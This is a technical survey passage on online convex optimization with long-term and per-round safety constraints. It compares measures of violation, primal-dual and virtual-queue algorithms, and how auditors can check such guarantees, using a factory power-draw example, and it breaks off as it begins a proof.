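# Online learning with long-term and per-round safety constraints

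## Regret, constraints and the ways of counting a violation

In online learning, an algorithm learns while it acts, with no separate training phase. In each round it picks an action, observes something about the outcome and updates itself before the next round begins, so its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) keeps changing for as long as it runs. Many online learners must also respect a constraint, such as a spending limit or a maximum temperature. For several families of these learners, researchers have proved upper bounds on how badly the learner can violate its constraint, sometimes in total over a long run and sometimes in every single round. The proofs count violations in different ways, and the differences matter a good deal for safety.

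### One round of play

The standard setting is online convex optimization, as presented in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019). In each round $t$, the learner chooses an action $x_t$ from a fixed set, then a loss function $f_t$ is revealed and the learner incurs the loss $f_t(x_t)$. *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) describes a constrained version, in which a constraint function $g_t$ is also revealed after the choice. An action $x$ is safe, or feasible, in round $t$ when $g_t(x) \le 0$. If a round has several constraints, they can be combined into one by taking their maximum.

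Violations occur because the learner acts before it knows the round's constraint. Some learners avoid this problem by choosing only actions they already know to be safe, which requires extra knowledge at the start. The losses and constraints need not follow a fixed distribution. Theorists describe them as chosen by an "adversary", who may see the learner's past and present actions. A bound that holds against an adversary also holds when the losses and constraints are random.

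The proofs rely on convexity, a Lipschitz condition and a bounded set of actions. A function is convex when, between any two actions, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those actions. It has Lipschitz constant $G$ when $|f(x)-f(y)| \le G\,\|x-y\|$, meaning it changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance. Convexity lets the learner infer something about every other action from the slope at the one it played. The Lipschitz constant and the bounded set of actions together prevent any single round from outweighing all the others.

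For example, suppose a controller at a factory with rooftop solar panels sets the power draw $x_t$, between 0 and 100 kilowatts, at the start of each hour. Its loss is the cost of electricity plus the cost of delayed work. The factory's hourly allowance $b_t$ depends on the sunshine and on how much power the neighbours use, and the controller learns it only when the hour is over. The constraint function is $g_t(x) = x - b_t$. Its graph is a straight line with slope 1, so it is convex and has Lipschitz constant 1. A value of $+3$ means the factory used three kilowatt-hours more than its allowance in that hour.

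### What the learner observes

With full feedback, the learner receives the whole of $f_t$ and $g_t$ after the round and can compute the loss and constraint value of any other action. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) adopts this assumption for constraints and justifies it with the example of network resource allocation, where the constraint is often linear and a few numbers determine the entire function. Under bandit feedback, the learner observes these values only for the action it played. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang's *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011), an early work on long-term constraints, makes the same distinction for losses, with a bandit algorithm observing the loss of its chosen decision but not the loss function.

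For the factory, the difference depends on the kind of limit. If the constraint is known to have the form $x - b_t$, one exact reading of the excess gives $b_t$ and therefore the whole function. One reading is not enough when a limit on a transformer's temperature replaces the allowance, because the temperature at 60 kilowatts does not determine the temperature at 70. If the meter is noisy, even the single value is uncertain.

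### Regret

No learner can guarantee a low total loss against arbitrary losses, since every available action might turn out to be expensive. Theorists therefore compare the learner with a comparator, the best allowed fixed action that someone could have picked with hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) \;-\; \min_{x^\star} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x^\star),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $x^\star$ ranges over the actions with $g_t(x^\star) \le 0$ in every round. A learner does well when its regret is sublinear, meaning that $\mathrm{Regret}_T / T$ shrinks to zero or below as $T$ grows. Its average loss is then, in the long run, no worse than the comparator's.

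A player can guarantee this even against an adversary, as a small unconstrained game in Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) shows. In each round, an adversary picks a secret number between 0 and 1, and the player guesses it and incurs a loss equal to the squared error. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of all the numbers. The player cannot know that average in advance but can guess the average so far, which round $t$ can shift by no more than about $1/t$. Adding up those shifts gives a regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$ for every sequence. After a million rounds, this bound is about 59, or less than 0.0001 per round.

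With constraints, the formula for regret only makes sense under common feasibility, the assumption that at least one fixed action is safe in every round. Some proofs need the stronger Slater's condition, that some action satisfies every constraint with a positive margin. At the factory, common feasibility requires a constant draw that stays within the lowest allowance of the period, which can make the comparator weak. If one dark afternoon lowers the allowance to 10 kilowatts, the comparator draws at most 10 kilowatts all year, and a controller that follows the weather may easily beat it and end with negative regret.

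A more demanding comparator would only have to respect the constraint over the run as a whole. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no learner can keep both regret and violation sublinear against such a comparator. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, recall that this is why the field gave it up. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, makes explicit a further limit, which is that regret is calculated from the losses and constraints that actually occurred. Suppose the grid operator cuts the allowance of sites that often overdraw. The comparator is then subject to the reduced allowances too, although a site that had behaved like the comparator might have kept the larger ones. A learner can therefore have low regret even though it has made its own circumstances worse.

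### Four measures of safety

Write $v_t = g_t(x_t)$ for the constraint value in round $t$ and $[a]_+$ for the larger of $a$ and 0. Aggarwal distinguishes three totals. Terminal violation is the positive part of the final sum,

$$V^{\mathrm{term}}_T = \Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\Big]_+ ,$$

so that safe rounds can cancel unsafe ones, whenever they occur. Budget violation is the largest overspend over any run of consecutive rounds,

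$$V^{\mathrm{budget}}_T = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_{1\le s\le e\le T}\ \sum_{t=s}^{e} v_t\Big\}.$$

Hard violation adds up only the excesses and allows no cancellation,

$$V^{\mathrm{hard}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} [v_t]_+ .$$

Per-round safety is a requirement of a different type. It demands that every action be safe, usually with a stated probability for the entire run:

$$\Pr\big(v_t \le 0 \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

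The three totals always satisfy $V^{\mathrm{term}}_T \le V^{\mathrm{budget}}_T \le V^{\mathrm{hard}}_T$. The left-hand inequality holds because budget violation is a maximum over intervals, and the whole run from round 1 to round $T$ is one of them. The right-hand inequality holds because dropping the negative values from an interval and adding the positive values from outside it never lowers the sum. When no value is negative, all three totals are equal. Aggarwal's alternating sequence, in the top row of the table below, shows how far apart they can be otherwise. The other rows are further possible records of the factory's controller, in kilowatt-hours.

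| Constraint values | Terminal | Budget | Hard | Unsafe hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, −1, +1, … ($T$ even) | 0 | 1 | $T/2$ | $T/2$ |
| −5, −5, +4, +4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| +1 once, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.01 in each of 100 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Which column counts depends on what happens at the site when the draw exceeds the allowance. Suppose a battery covers the difference. It starts full, drains when the controller overspends and refills when it underspends, but never beyond its capacity. Its shortfall $\Gamma_t$ then follows a simple recursion:

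$$\Gamma_0 = 0, \qquad \Gamma_t = [\Gamma_{t-1} + v_t]_+ .$$

The largest shortfall in the run equals the budget violation, so, ignoring charging losses, the battery meets every demand if and only if its capacity is at least that large. With the alternating values, a one-kilowatt-hour battery is enough however long the run lasts. In the second row, the final balance looks excellent, but a five-kilowatt-hour battery would run out in the last hour because it was already full when the early savings came in. Terminal violation does not capture this failure. Many learning algorithms keep a similar running balance, called a virtual queue, and use it to set the constraint's weight.

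Now suppose that a breaker trips at any excess and stops production. Savings in other hours can't make up for a trip, and the alternating controller, which looks harmless with a battery, shuts the factory down every second hour. Hard violation is a more suitable measure here because it is zero exactly when every round is safe. But a small positive value doesn't tell us how often the breaker trips. In the last two rows, the same total of 1 corresponds to one trip in one case and a hundred in the other. A sublinear bound doesn't help much either. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, a hard violation of $\sqrt{T}$ is about 94 kilowatt-hours, or 0.01 per hour on average, which still allows about 94 separate hours at one kilowatt over the limit. *Structure-Dependent Regret* accurately concludes that sublinear violation means the constraints hold on average, but a factory with a breaker needs them to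 hold in every round.

Only the formula reliably shows which kind of violation a paper measures, because papers use the same names differently. The abbreviation CCV, for cumulative constraint violation, means hard violation in Sinha and Vaze and in Sarkar and Sinha, but terminal violation in Aggarwal. The alternating controller therefore has a CCV of $T/2$ by the first definition and 0 by the second. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses "per-round violation" for a total over all rounds, which has little to do with per-round safety. Its formula also sums the constraints within each round before removing negative values, so slack in one constraint can hide an excess in another.

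Bounds also differ in when they apply. An anytime guarantee holds at every round simultaneously, while other guarantees refer to a horizon the designer fixed in advance. Sarkar and Sinha point out that an algorithm tuned to a horizon $T$ may have a violation bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ even at an early round $t$, where an anytime algorithm would have one of order $\sqrt{t}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If an inspector arrives after the first 100 hours of the factory's year, these bounds are roughly 94 and 10 kilowatt-hours, respectively.

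### Why an auditor might inspect the update rule

An auditor is an outside party who uses the learner's code, records or both to judge whether the learner is safe. A test of the current policy applies only to that policy, which the next update replaces.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how quickly such evidence can age. Facchini asked language models to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. When Facchini repeated it a year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route used in the first audit. The fourth was still available under the same dated identifier, and the prompts were identical to the byte, but its overall pattern of bias had shifted (p = 0.005 on a joint test of nine effects, none individually significant under the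 strictest correction). Because these were ordinary commercial models rather than online learners, the study is evidence only about how long audits stay valid.

The interval can be far shorter when a system learns in use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. At its fastest pace, Cursor would release more than four hundred versions in three months.

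One response is to assess how a system may change instead of assessing each changed version. In Ajarra and Basu's approach to auditing fairness, the owner declares the class of models to which it may move, and the auditor identifies the models in that class that would preserve the audited property. Regulators have adopted a similar idea. Under *Recital 128* of the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after its release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them beforehand and the original conformity assessment covered them. Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makers of AI-enabled medical devices can submit their planned modifications along with the method for developing and validating them. The agency reviews the plan once, and the modifications in it need no further submission.

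A mathematical proof would suit the purpose well, though neither document asks for one. A theorem about an update rule covers every sequence of losses and constraints that meets its assumptions, and therefore every policy the rule will produce on those sequences. In the foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi similarly notes that regret evaluates a learning algorithm running on a sequence of data, not a finished model. An auditor who understood the rule would not have to start again after each update. However, these theorems concern fairly simple algorithms under exact conditions. Cursor has no such theorem for Composer, a large neural network, and relies on tests run before each release.

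Before relying on a theorem of this kind, an auditor has to settle three questions. The first is which of the four measures the theorem bounds, against which comparator and by what time. The second is whether the bound applies to the deployed system, with its real meters, real losses and any shortcuts the programmers took. The third is whether someone outside the company can check the answers, given only the code, the hourly records, or some part of either.

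## Constraints that must hold over the long run

The oldest guarantees for constrained online learners limit only the total violation at the end of the run, so slack in one round can offset a violation in another. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) used a small counterexample to prove an impossibility result for the case where the comparator can also offset violations across rounds. Most later algorithms are ways of working around this result.

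### The comparator that no learner can match

The counterexample is a repeated game in which each side has two options. In the factory example, each hour is either sunny or cloudy, and the controller must choose full or low load before observing the weather. The proof uses rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed.

| | Sunny hour | Cloudy hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | reward 1, constraint −1 | reward 1, constraint +1 |
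| Low load | reward 0, constraint −1 | reward −1, constraint −1 |

Full load always earns more, but in a cloudy hour it exceeds the allowance by one unit. Let $q$ be the share of cloudy hours. A comparator that runs at full load in a fixed share $\alpha$ of the hours, regardless of the weather, has an average constraint value of $2\alpha q - 1$. If at most half the hours are cloudy, it can run at full load all the time and earn 1 per hour. Otherwise it must reduce $\alpha$ to $1/(2q)$.

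The adversary controls the weather and repeats two steps:

1. Send clouds until the controller has run at full load in no more than three quarters of all hours so far.
2. Send sunshine for as many hours as the clouds have just lasted.

Suppose one of the cloudy phases never ends. The controller then runs at full load more than three quarters of the time while almost every hour is cloudy, so its average constraint value settles at +0.5 or higher and its violation grows in proportion to $T$.

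Now suppose that every cloudy phase ends. At the end of each sunny phase, exactly half of all hours so far have been cloudy, so the comparator could have run at full load throughout, earning 1 per hour with a balanced budget. By the end of the preceding cloudy phase, the controller had spent at least a quarter of its time at low load. The sunny phase was no longer than the time before it, so low-load hours still make up at least an eighth of the total. These hours earn at most 0, so the controller's average reward is at most 7/8. Its regret is therefore at least $T/8$ at the end of every cycle.

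Suppose the first cloudy phase ends after 1,000 hours, 750 of them at full load. The controller then runs at full load through 1,000 sunny hours. By then it has earned 1,500, against the comparator's 2,000, and has 500 units of allowance left. Its caution was a mistake only because the sun came back, which it could not have predicted.

An adversary can force linear regret without reacting to the learner. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, recount an example by Immorlica and colleagues with two possible futures. A learner has a budget of $T/2$ and can spend one unit or nothing in each round. Each unit spent in the first half of the run earns 1/2. Each unit spent in the second half earns 1 in the good future and nothing in the bad one. The best fixed strategy earns $3T/8$ in the good future, by spending with probability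 1/2 in every round, and $T/4$ in the bad one, by spending from the start until the budget runs out. If the learner spends $s$ units in the first half, its regret is at least $s/2 - T/8$ in the good future and $T/4 - s/2$ in the bad one. These bounds sum to $T/8$, so for any $s$, one of them is at least $T/16$.

Mannor and colleagues also showed that a learner can achieve the closed convex hull of the comparator's reward, which here means the highest convex function of $q$ that never exceeds that reward. In the weather game, this function is the straight line $1-q$. When half the hours are cloudy, the comparator earns an average of 1 and a learner can guarantee 1/2. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more.

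### Comparators within reach

The usual solution is common feasibility, which holds the comparator to a stricter standard than the learner. This can make the comparator much weaker. Suppose the controller in the weather game can also choose intermediate loads, with rewards and constraint values proportional to the load. A comparator that has to be safe in every hour can then use at most half load, so it earns $(1-q)/2$ per hour, half of what the strategy of Mannor and colleagues guarantees.

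Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious Regret Minimization*, proposed comparators between the two extremes. Theirs must balance the budget over every window of $K$ consecutive rounds:

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+K-1} g_\tau(x^\star) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } t \le T-K+1 .$$

With $K=1$ this is common feasibility, and with $K=T$ it is the comparator from 2009. The designer sets the algorithm's parameter $V$ between $K$ and $T$. Regret is of order $KT/V + \sqrt T$ and terminal violation is of order $\sqrt{VT}$, so a larger $V$ lowers the first bound and raises the second. Both can be sublinear whenever $K$ grows more slowly than $T$. Setting $V = K^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ makes both of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For the factory's year of 8,760 hours, ignoring constants, each bound is about 1,200 for 24-hour windows and 2,300 for week-long windows.

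Longer windows tend to make the comparator stronger. In simulated advertising auctions, Liakopoulos and colleagues found that a comparator with $K=1$ could have an excess loss of up to 85 per cent relative to one with $K=T$. But a longer window can also make the comparator weaker. In one of their examples, an advertiser has a budget of 30 for three rounds with prices of 10, 0 and 8. The largest constant purchase is 1 if the budget constraint must hold in every round and 2 if it must hold over every two-round window. It falls to 5/3 with a single window of three rounds, because only that window includes both expensive rounds.

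Sinha and Vaze make a similar assumption, called S-feasibility, under which some fixed action satisfies the constraint in total over every interval of $S$ rounds. Their learner does not need $S$ as an input, and its budget violation is at most of order $\max(\sqrt{ST}, S)$. For $S = 24$ this is about 460 over the year, again without constants. However, the result is for a problem with constraints but no losses, so the learner has nothing to gain from overspending.

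Aggarwal points out that the window in a window guarantee restricts only the comparator, while budget violation depends on what the learner does. A learner that competes with a comparator balanced every 24 hours may therefore stay in deficit for weeks.

Other researchers changed the comparator or the guarantee. Braverman and colleagues admit a comparator only if its spending is close to even over time. They measure how much spending would have to move, and how far, to bring every round within its equal share of the budget. If $D$ is the permitted amount of movement, their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{D}$ for a fixed set of strategies, which is sublinear as long as $D$ grows more slowly than $T^2$. This condition excludes a strategy that spends everything in the first half of the run. Castiglioni and Celli (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term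 Constraints*, keep the comparator that only has to meet the long-term constraint and prove a guarantee against it even when an adversary chooses the rewards and constraints. Sublinear regret is impossible in that setting, and according to Braverman and colleagues, the best possible guarantee is a constant fraction of the comparator's reward.

### A price that rises with the violation

Most algorithms for long-term constraints penalize violations with a weight that they adjust as they go. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang developed a method of this kind in *Trading Regret for Efficiency* for a known, fixed constraint function $g$. Their aim was to reduce computation, not to ensure safety. When $g$ is known, a learner can stay safe by projection, which moves every unsafe action to the nearest safe one, but this takes a lot of computation when the set of safe actions is complicated. Their method allows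 violations in individual rounds so that each update takes less computation.

A simpler idea is to add a fixed penalty for violations to the loss and run ordinary gradient descent. Suppose the factory has a constant limit of 50 kilowatts and the penalty is 20 cents for each kilowatt above it. If an extra kilowatt saves 30 cents' worth of delayed work, gradient descent will push the draw up to the maximum of 100 kilowatts and leave it there, adding 50 kilowatt-hours to the violation every hour. A penalty of 40 cents would prevent this, but it would fail in the same way once an extra kilowatt saved 50 cents. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that for every fixed penalty, there are losses and a constraint for which either the regret or the violation grows linearly.

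They therefore let the penalty respond to the learner's behaviour. Their starting point is a Lagrangian, a function that combines the loss with the priced constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}_t(x,\lambda) = f_t(x) + \lambda\, g(x) - \tfrac{\theta}{2}\lambda^2 .$$

The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price per unit of violation, and the last term, with a small constant $\theta$, stops it from growing too large. After each round, the learner takes one step in the action and one in the price:

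$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta\,(\nabla f_t(x_t) + \lambda_t \nabla g(x_t))\big), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \big[\lambda_t + \eta\,(g(x_t) - \theta\lambda_t)\big]_+ .$$

The first is a descent step, which moves the action towards a lower value of the Lagrangian. $\Pi$ is also a projection, but onto a simple outer set, such as the range from 0 to 100 kilowatts. The second is an ascent step, which raises the price after a round over the limit and lowers it after a round under the limit. The step size $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$. Optimization theorists call the action the primal variable and the price the dual variable, so methods of this type are known as primal-dual. At the factory, the price starts at zero and climbs while the draw is above 50 kilowatts. Once the price passes 30 cents, the draw begins to fall.

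Both of the method's rates follow from a single inequality. For constants $a$ and $c$ that do not depend on $T$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T + \frac{\big(V^{\mathrm{term}}_T\big)^2}{c\sqrt T} \;\le\; a\sqrt T .$$

The second term is never negative, so the regret is at most $a\sqrt T$. The regret can be negative, though, because a learner that violates the constraint may do better than the comparator. Its advantage is at most some constant $F$ per round, so the regret is at least $-FT$. This gives $(V^{\mathrm{term}}_T)^2 \le c\sqrt T\,(a\sqrt T + FT)$, and the violation is of order $T^{3/4}$. Without constants, that is about 906 kilowatt-hours over the factory's year, compared with 94 for $\sqrt T$. The worse exponent is needed only for learners that gain a lot by violating the constraint. If the regret is zero or positive, the same inequality limits the violation to order $\sqrt T$.

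A second version of the algorithm has no cumulative violation after $T$ rounds. It aims for $g(x) \le -\gamma$ instead of $g(x) \le 0$, with a margin $\gamma = bT^{-1/4}$ for a suitable constant $b$. The learner may exceed this tighter limit by a total of up to $bT^{3/4}$, but the margin also adds up to $bT^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so $\sum_t g(x_t) \le 0$.

With the tighter limit, the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, because the best action within that limit can be worse than the original comparator by up to $G\gamma/\sigma$ per round. Here $G$ is the Lipschitz constant, and $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the steepness of $g$ at the tighter boundary, which the theorem has to assume. For the 50-kilowatt limit, the slope is 1, and a margin of $\gamma$ lowers the limit by $\gamma$ kilowatts. If $g$ were almost flat near its boundary, the same margin could rule out most of the safe actions. The guarantee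 of zero total violation also applies only at the end of a horizon the designer chose in advance, so the draw may exceed 50 kilowatts in many individual hours along the way.

### The virtual queue

When the constraint changes from round to round, many algorithms base the price on a virtual queue, the running balance

$$Q(0) = 0, \qquad Q(t) = \max\{Q(t-1) + g_t(x_t),\, 0\}.$$

This recursion describes the shortfall of the factory's battery. It is also closely related to the multiplier above, since with $\theta = 0$ and a constraint that may change, the ascent step gives $\lambda_{t+1} = \eta\,Q(t)$.

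The total overspend never exceeds the final balance. By definition, $Q(t)$ is at least $Q(t-1) + g_t(x_t)$, so $g_t(x_t) \le Q(t) - Q(t-1)$. When we add these inequalities from round 1 to round $T$, the intermediate balances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t) \le Q(T) - Q(0) = Q(T).$$

The same inequalities help to prove that, as with the battery, the largest balance equals the budget violation. Adding them from round $s$ to round $e$ gives an overspend of at most $Q(e) - Q(s-1)$, which is no more than $Q(e)$, so no interval's overspend can exceed the largest balance. Conversely, take any round $e$ with a positive balance, and let $s-1$ be the last earlier round with a zero balance. The balance stays positive from $s$ to $e$, so the maximum in the recursion has no effect and $Q(e)$ equals $g_s(x_s) + \dots + g_e(x_e)$. Every positive balance is thus the overspend of some interval, so the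 largest balance can't exceed the largest overspend. Sinha and Vaze use this identity, familiar from queueing theory, to control the overspend on all intervals by controlling the largest balance.

Here is the balance for a run of five rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint value | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Balance $Q(t)$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

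The constraint values add up to −0.3, so the terminal violation is zero. The final balance is also zero. The budget violation is 0.7, the balance after round 2. The hard violation is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0.

An auditor can recompute the balance from the logged constraint values with one addition and one comparison per round. This requires a complete and accurate log, but not the losses or the learner's code. Recomputing the balance is also safer than reading the learner's stored value, because published algorithms often store something slightly different.

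For instance, Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, set the new balance to the larger of $Q(t-1) + g(x_t)$ and $-g(x_t)$. Leaving out a scaling factor, their queue for the five values above would be 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, peaking after the round with the largest saving. The final balance is still an upper bound on the total overspend, but the largest balance no longer equals the budget violation. Liakopoulos and colleagues update their queue with a prediction of the constraint value, extrapolated from the previous round, instead of the value itself.

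### What Slater's condition buys

Bounding the balance also bounds the overspend, so the learner needs to keep the balance small. This is much easier under Slater's condition, which requires that some action $\hat x$ satisfy the constraint with a margin, $g(\hat x) \le -\varepsilon$. Yu and Neely assume this condition for a fixed constraint. In each round, their learner picks the action that minimizes the sum of three terms: a linear estimate of the loss, the constraint value multiplied by a weight that grows with the balance, and a penalty for moving far from the previous action.

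The learner could always have picked $\hat x$, so the action it picks has a sum no higher than that of $\hat x$. When the balance is large, the constraint term dominates the sum, so the chosen action, like $\hat x$, must have a negative constraint value. The balance therefore falls whenever it is above a threshold, part of which grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Since a single round can raise the balance only by a limited amount, the balance never gets far above the threshold.

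Yu and Neely use this argument to obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$ and a total violation below a constant that does not grow with $T$. Their proof limits the balance in every round. Adding up the changes in the balance over any interval then shows that the same constant bounds the budget violation over that interval, so a battery of fixed size would be enough for a run of any length.

The size of that battery depends heavily on the margin $\varepsilon$. With the same 50-kilowatt limit and draws between 0 and 100 kilowatts, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 50, and Yu and Neely's formula gives a bound of about 400 kilowatt-hours. If the machines cannot run below 49 kilowatts, $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 1 and the bound rises to about 7,700. The learner can run without knowing $\varepsilon$, but an auditor needs it to calculate the bound. If the designer doesn't know the horizon $T$ in advance,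 the learner must restart with a doubled horizon each time the current one runs out, and the bound on the violation grows to order $\log T$.

Sinha and Vaze object to Slater's condition because $\varepsilon$ may be arbitrarily small, which makes bounds of this type arbitrarily loose. The condition also excludes any constraint function that is never negative, including functions of the form $\max(0, g_t)$, which algorithms for hard violation rely on.

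### Random constraints without a margin

The same problem arises when the constraints are random. Suppose the factory's allowance is 40 or 60 kilowatts with equal probability, independently in each hour. A comparator that must be safe in every hour can draw only 40 kilowatts, whereas one that must be safe in expectation can draw 50. The second comparator resembles the one from 2009, but the impossibility result does not apply because no adversary chooses the constraints in response to the learner. An earlier algorithm by Yu, Neely and Wei could compete with the second comparator, but their analysis needed Slater's condition, and their violation bound was of order $\sqrt T/\varepsilon$.

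Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, removed that assumption. Under Slater's condition, it is the margin that pulls the balance down. Yu and colleagues instead subtract an amount $R_t$ in every update:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) - R_t .$$

In the descent step, the constraint has the weight $w_t = \gamma_t e^{\gamma_t Q_t}$, which rises exponentially with the balance. The parameter $\gamma_t$ shrinks over time, roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. In simplified form, their proof rests on the inequality

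$$\mathrm{Regret}_T + e^{\gamma_{T+1} Q_{T+1}} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt T + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t w_t^2} \;-\; \sum_t w_t R_t \;+\; \sum_t w_t\, g_t(x^\star).$$

The last sum is zero or negative in expectation, because $x^\star$ is safe in expectation and the weight $w_t$ depends only on earlier rounds. The difficult term is the square root of the summed squares. Yu and colleagues choose $R_t$ to be roughly the amount by which this square root grows in round $t$, divided by $w_t$. The products $w_t R_t$ then add up to the whole square root and cancel it.

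These deductions do not reduce the actual constraint violation. The actual total of the constraint values is $Q_{T+1} + \sum_t R_t$, so an algorithm with large deductions could keep a small balance while violating the constraint badly. Yu and colleagues therefore also had to prove that the sum of the deductions grows sublinearly. This gives an auditor another reason to recompute the balance from the constraint values.

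In expectation, the algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$ and a signed violation of order $\sqrt T \log T$. But an expectation is an average over all the runs that chance could have produced, and an auditor has the records of only one. With different parameters, Yu and colleagues obtain bounds that hold for a single run with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = O\big(\sqrt T + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\big), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t) = O\big(\sqrt T\,\log(T/\delta) + \log^{3/2}(T/\delta)\big).$$

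Choosing a very small $\delta$ loosens the bounds only slightly, because $\delta$ appears only inside logarithms. The algorithm does not need to know the horizon in advance. Both results assume that the constraints are drawn independently from one distribution, which is doubtful for an allowance that varies with sunlight over the day and the seasons.

A bound's constants can matter more than its rate. In the version with expected guarantees, $\gamma_t$ is at most $1/(12G\sqrt t)$, where $G$ is now the largest possible constraint value, and the proof bounds the balance by a logarithm divided by $\gamma_T$. In the factory example, $G$ is 60 kilowatt-hours, so after a year the bound is at least 67,000 kilowatt-hours times a logarithmic factor of more than ten, or over 670,000 kilowatt-hours. A controller that exceeded its allowance by 60 kilowatt-hours every hour would reach only about 526,000.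 The bound would take several years to become informative for this factory, even though its rate is close to the best possible.

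## Bounds that count every violation

The bounds for long-term constraints allow a learner to violate the constraint in one round and make up for it in another. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, give an extreme example in which a constraint value of −1,000 is followed by a thousand values of +1. The running total never rises above zero, so the terminal violation is zero throughout, but the learner breaks the constraint in every round after the first and has a hard violation of 1,000.

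Algorithms that limit hard violation usually prevent such offsetting by clipping the constraint function at zero, replacing $g_t(x)$ with $[g_t(x)]_+$. At the factory, a draw five kilowatts below the allowance and a draw exactly at the allowance then both count as zero, so the controller cannot use a low draw to offset a later excess. Clipping also preserves the properties that the proofs need. The clipped function is convex because it is the larger of two convex functions, $g_t$ and zero, and it is no steeper than $g_t$.

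However, the comparator must be safe in every round, so that its clipped value is always zero. Yu and colleagues rely on this to extend their algorithm for random constraints to hard violation against an adversary. A comparator that is safe only on average has a positive clipped value in every round where it violates the constraint. With the random allowance of 40 or 60 kilowatts, for example, a constant draw of 50 is safe on average but has a clipped excess of 10 kilowatt-hours in half of all hours.

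### Reacting a round late

Guo and colleagues built their algorithm, RECOO, around clipped constraints. After round $t$, it chooses the next action $x_{t+1}$ by minimizing

$$\langle \nabla f_t(x_t),\, x - x_t\rangle \;+\; Q_t\,\gamma_t\,[g_t(x)]_+ \;+\; \sqrt t\,\|x-x_t\|^2 .$$

The first term is a linear estimate of the loss, the second penalizes violations of the latest constraint, and the third discourages large moves. The multiplier $Q_t$ grows with each violation, as in a virtual queue, but RECOO also keeps it at or above $\sqrt t$. Without this minimum, the multiplier would be near zero for a learner with no recent violations, and the learner could take an aggressive action. The factor $\gamma_t = t^{1/2+\epsilon}$, with $\epsilon > 0$, raises the total weight on the constraint to at least $t^{1+\epsilon}$.

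This weight is very effective when the constraint never changes. A violation can reduce the loss by at most a constant per round, so dividing by $t^{1+\epsilon}$ keeps the total violation bounded, however long the run. For a fixed constraint, Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, had reached a hard violation of order $T^{1/4}$ with regret of order $\sqrt T$. Guo and colleagues reduced the violation to a constant, without Slater's condition. If the Lipschitz constants and the diameter $D$ of the action set (the largest distance between two actions) are all 1, their bound is 4 for $\epsilon = 1$ and 103 for $\epsilon = 0.01$, one of the values they found sufficient in experiments.

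When the constraints change, RECOO penalizes $x_{t+1}$ according to $g_t$, but the violation at $x_{t+1}$ is measured by $g_{t+1}$. The proof can still compare successive actions, because $x_t$ violates $g_t$ by at most $G\,\|x_t - x_{t+1}\|$ more than $x_{t+1}$ does. The main quantity to control is therefore the total distance between successive actions. The penalty on large moves keeps the sum of the squared distances to order $\sqrt T$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the distances is then at most order $\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt T} = T^{3/4}$, which is also the order of the violation.

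In 2022 this was the best known rate for arbitrary convex constraints when regret is of order $\sqrt T$. Guo and colleagues listed it as an open problem whether any learner could do better without Slater's condition, even if rounds that satisfy the constraints with room to spare can cancel violations in other rounds.

### An exponential penalty

Sinha and Vaze solved the problem in 2024 with a simpler algorithm. It combines each round's loss and constraint into one artificial loss and passes it to an ordinary online learner, which need not be designed to handle constraints. The proof is short enough to give in full.

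Let $G$ be a Lipschitz constant for all losses and constraints. The algorithm first rescales both functions and clips the constraint:

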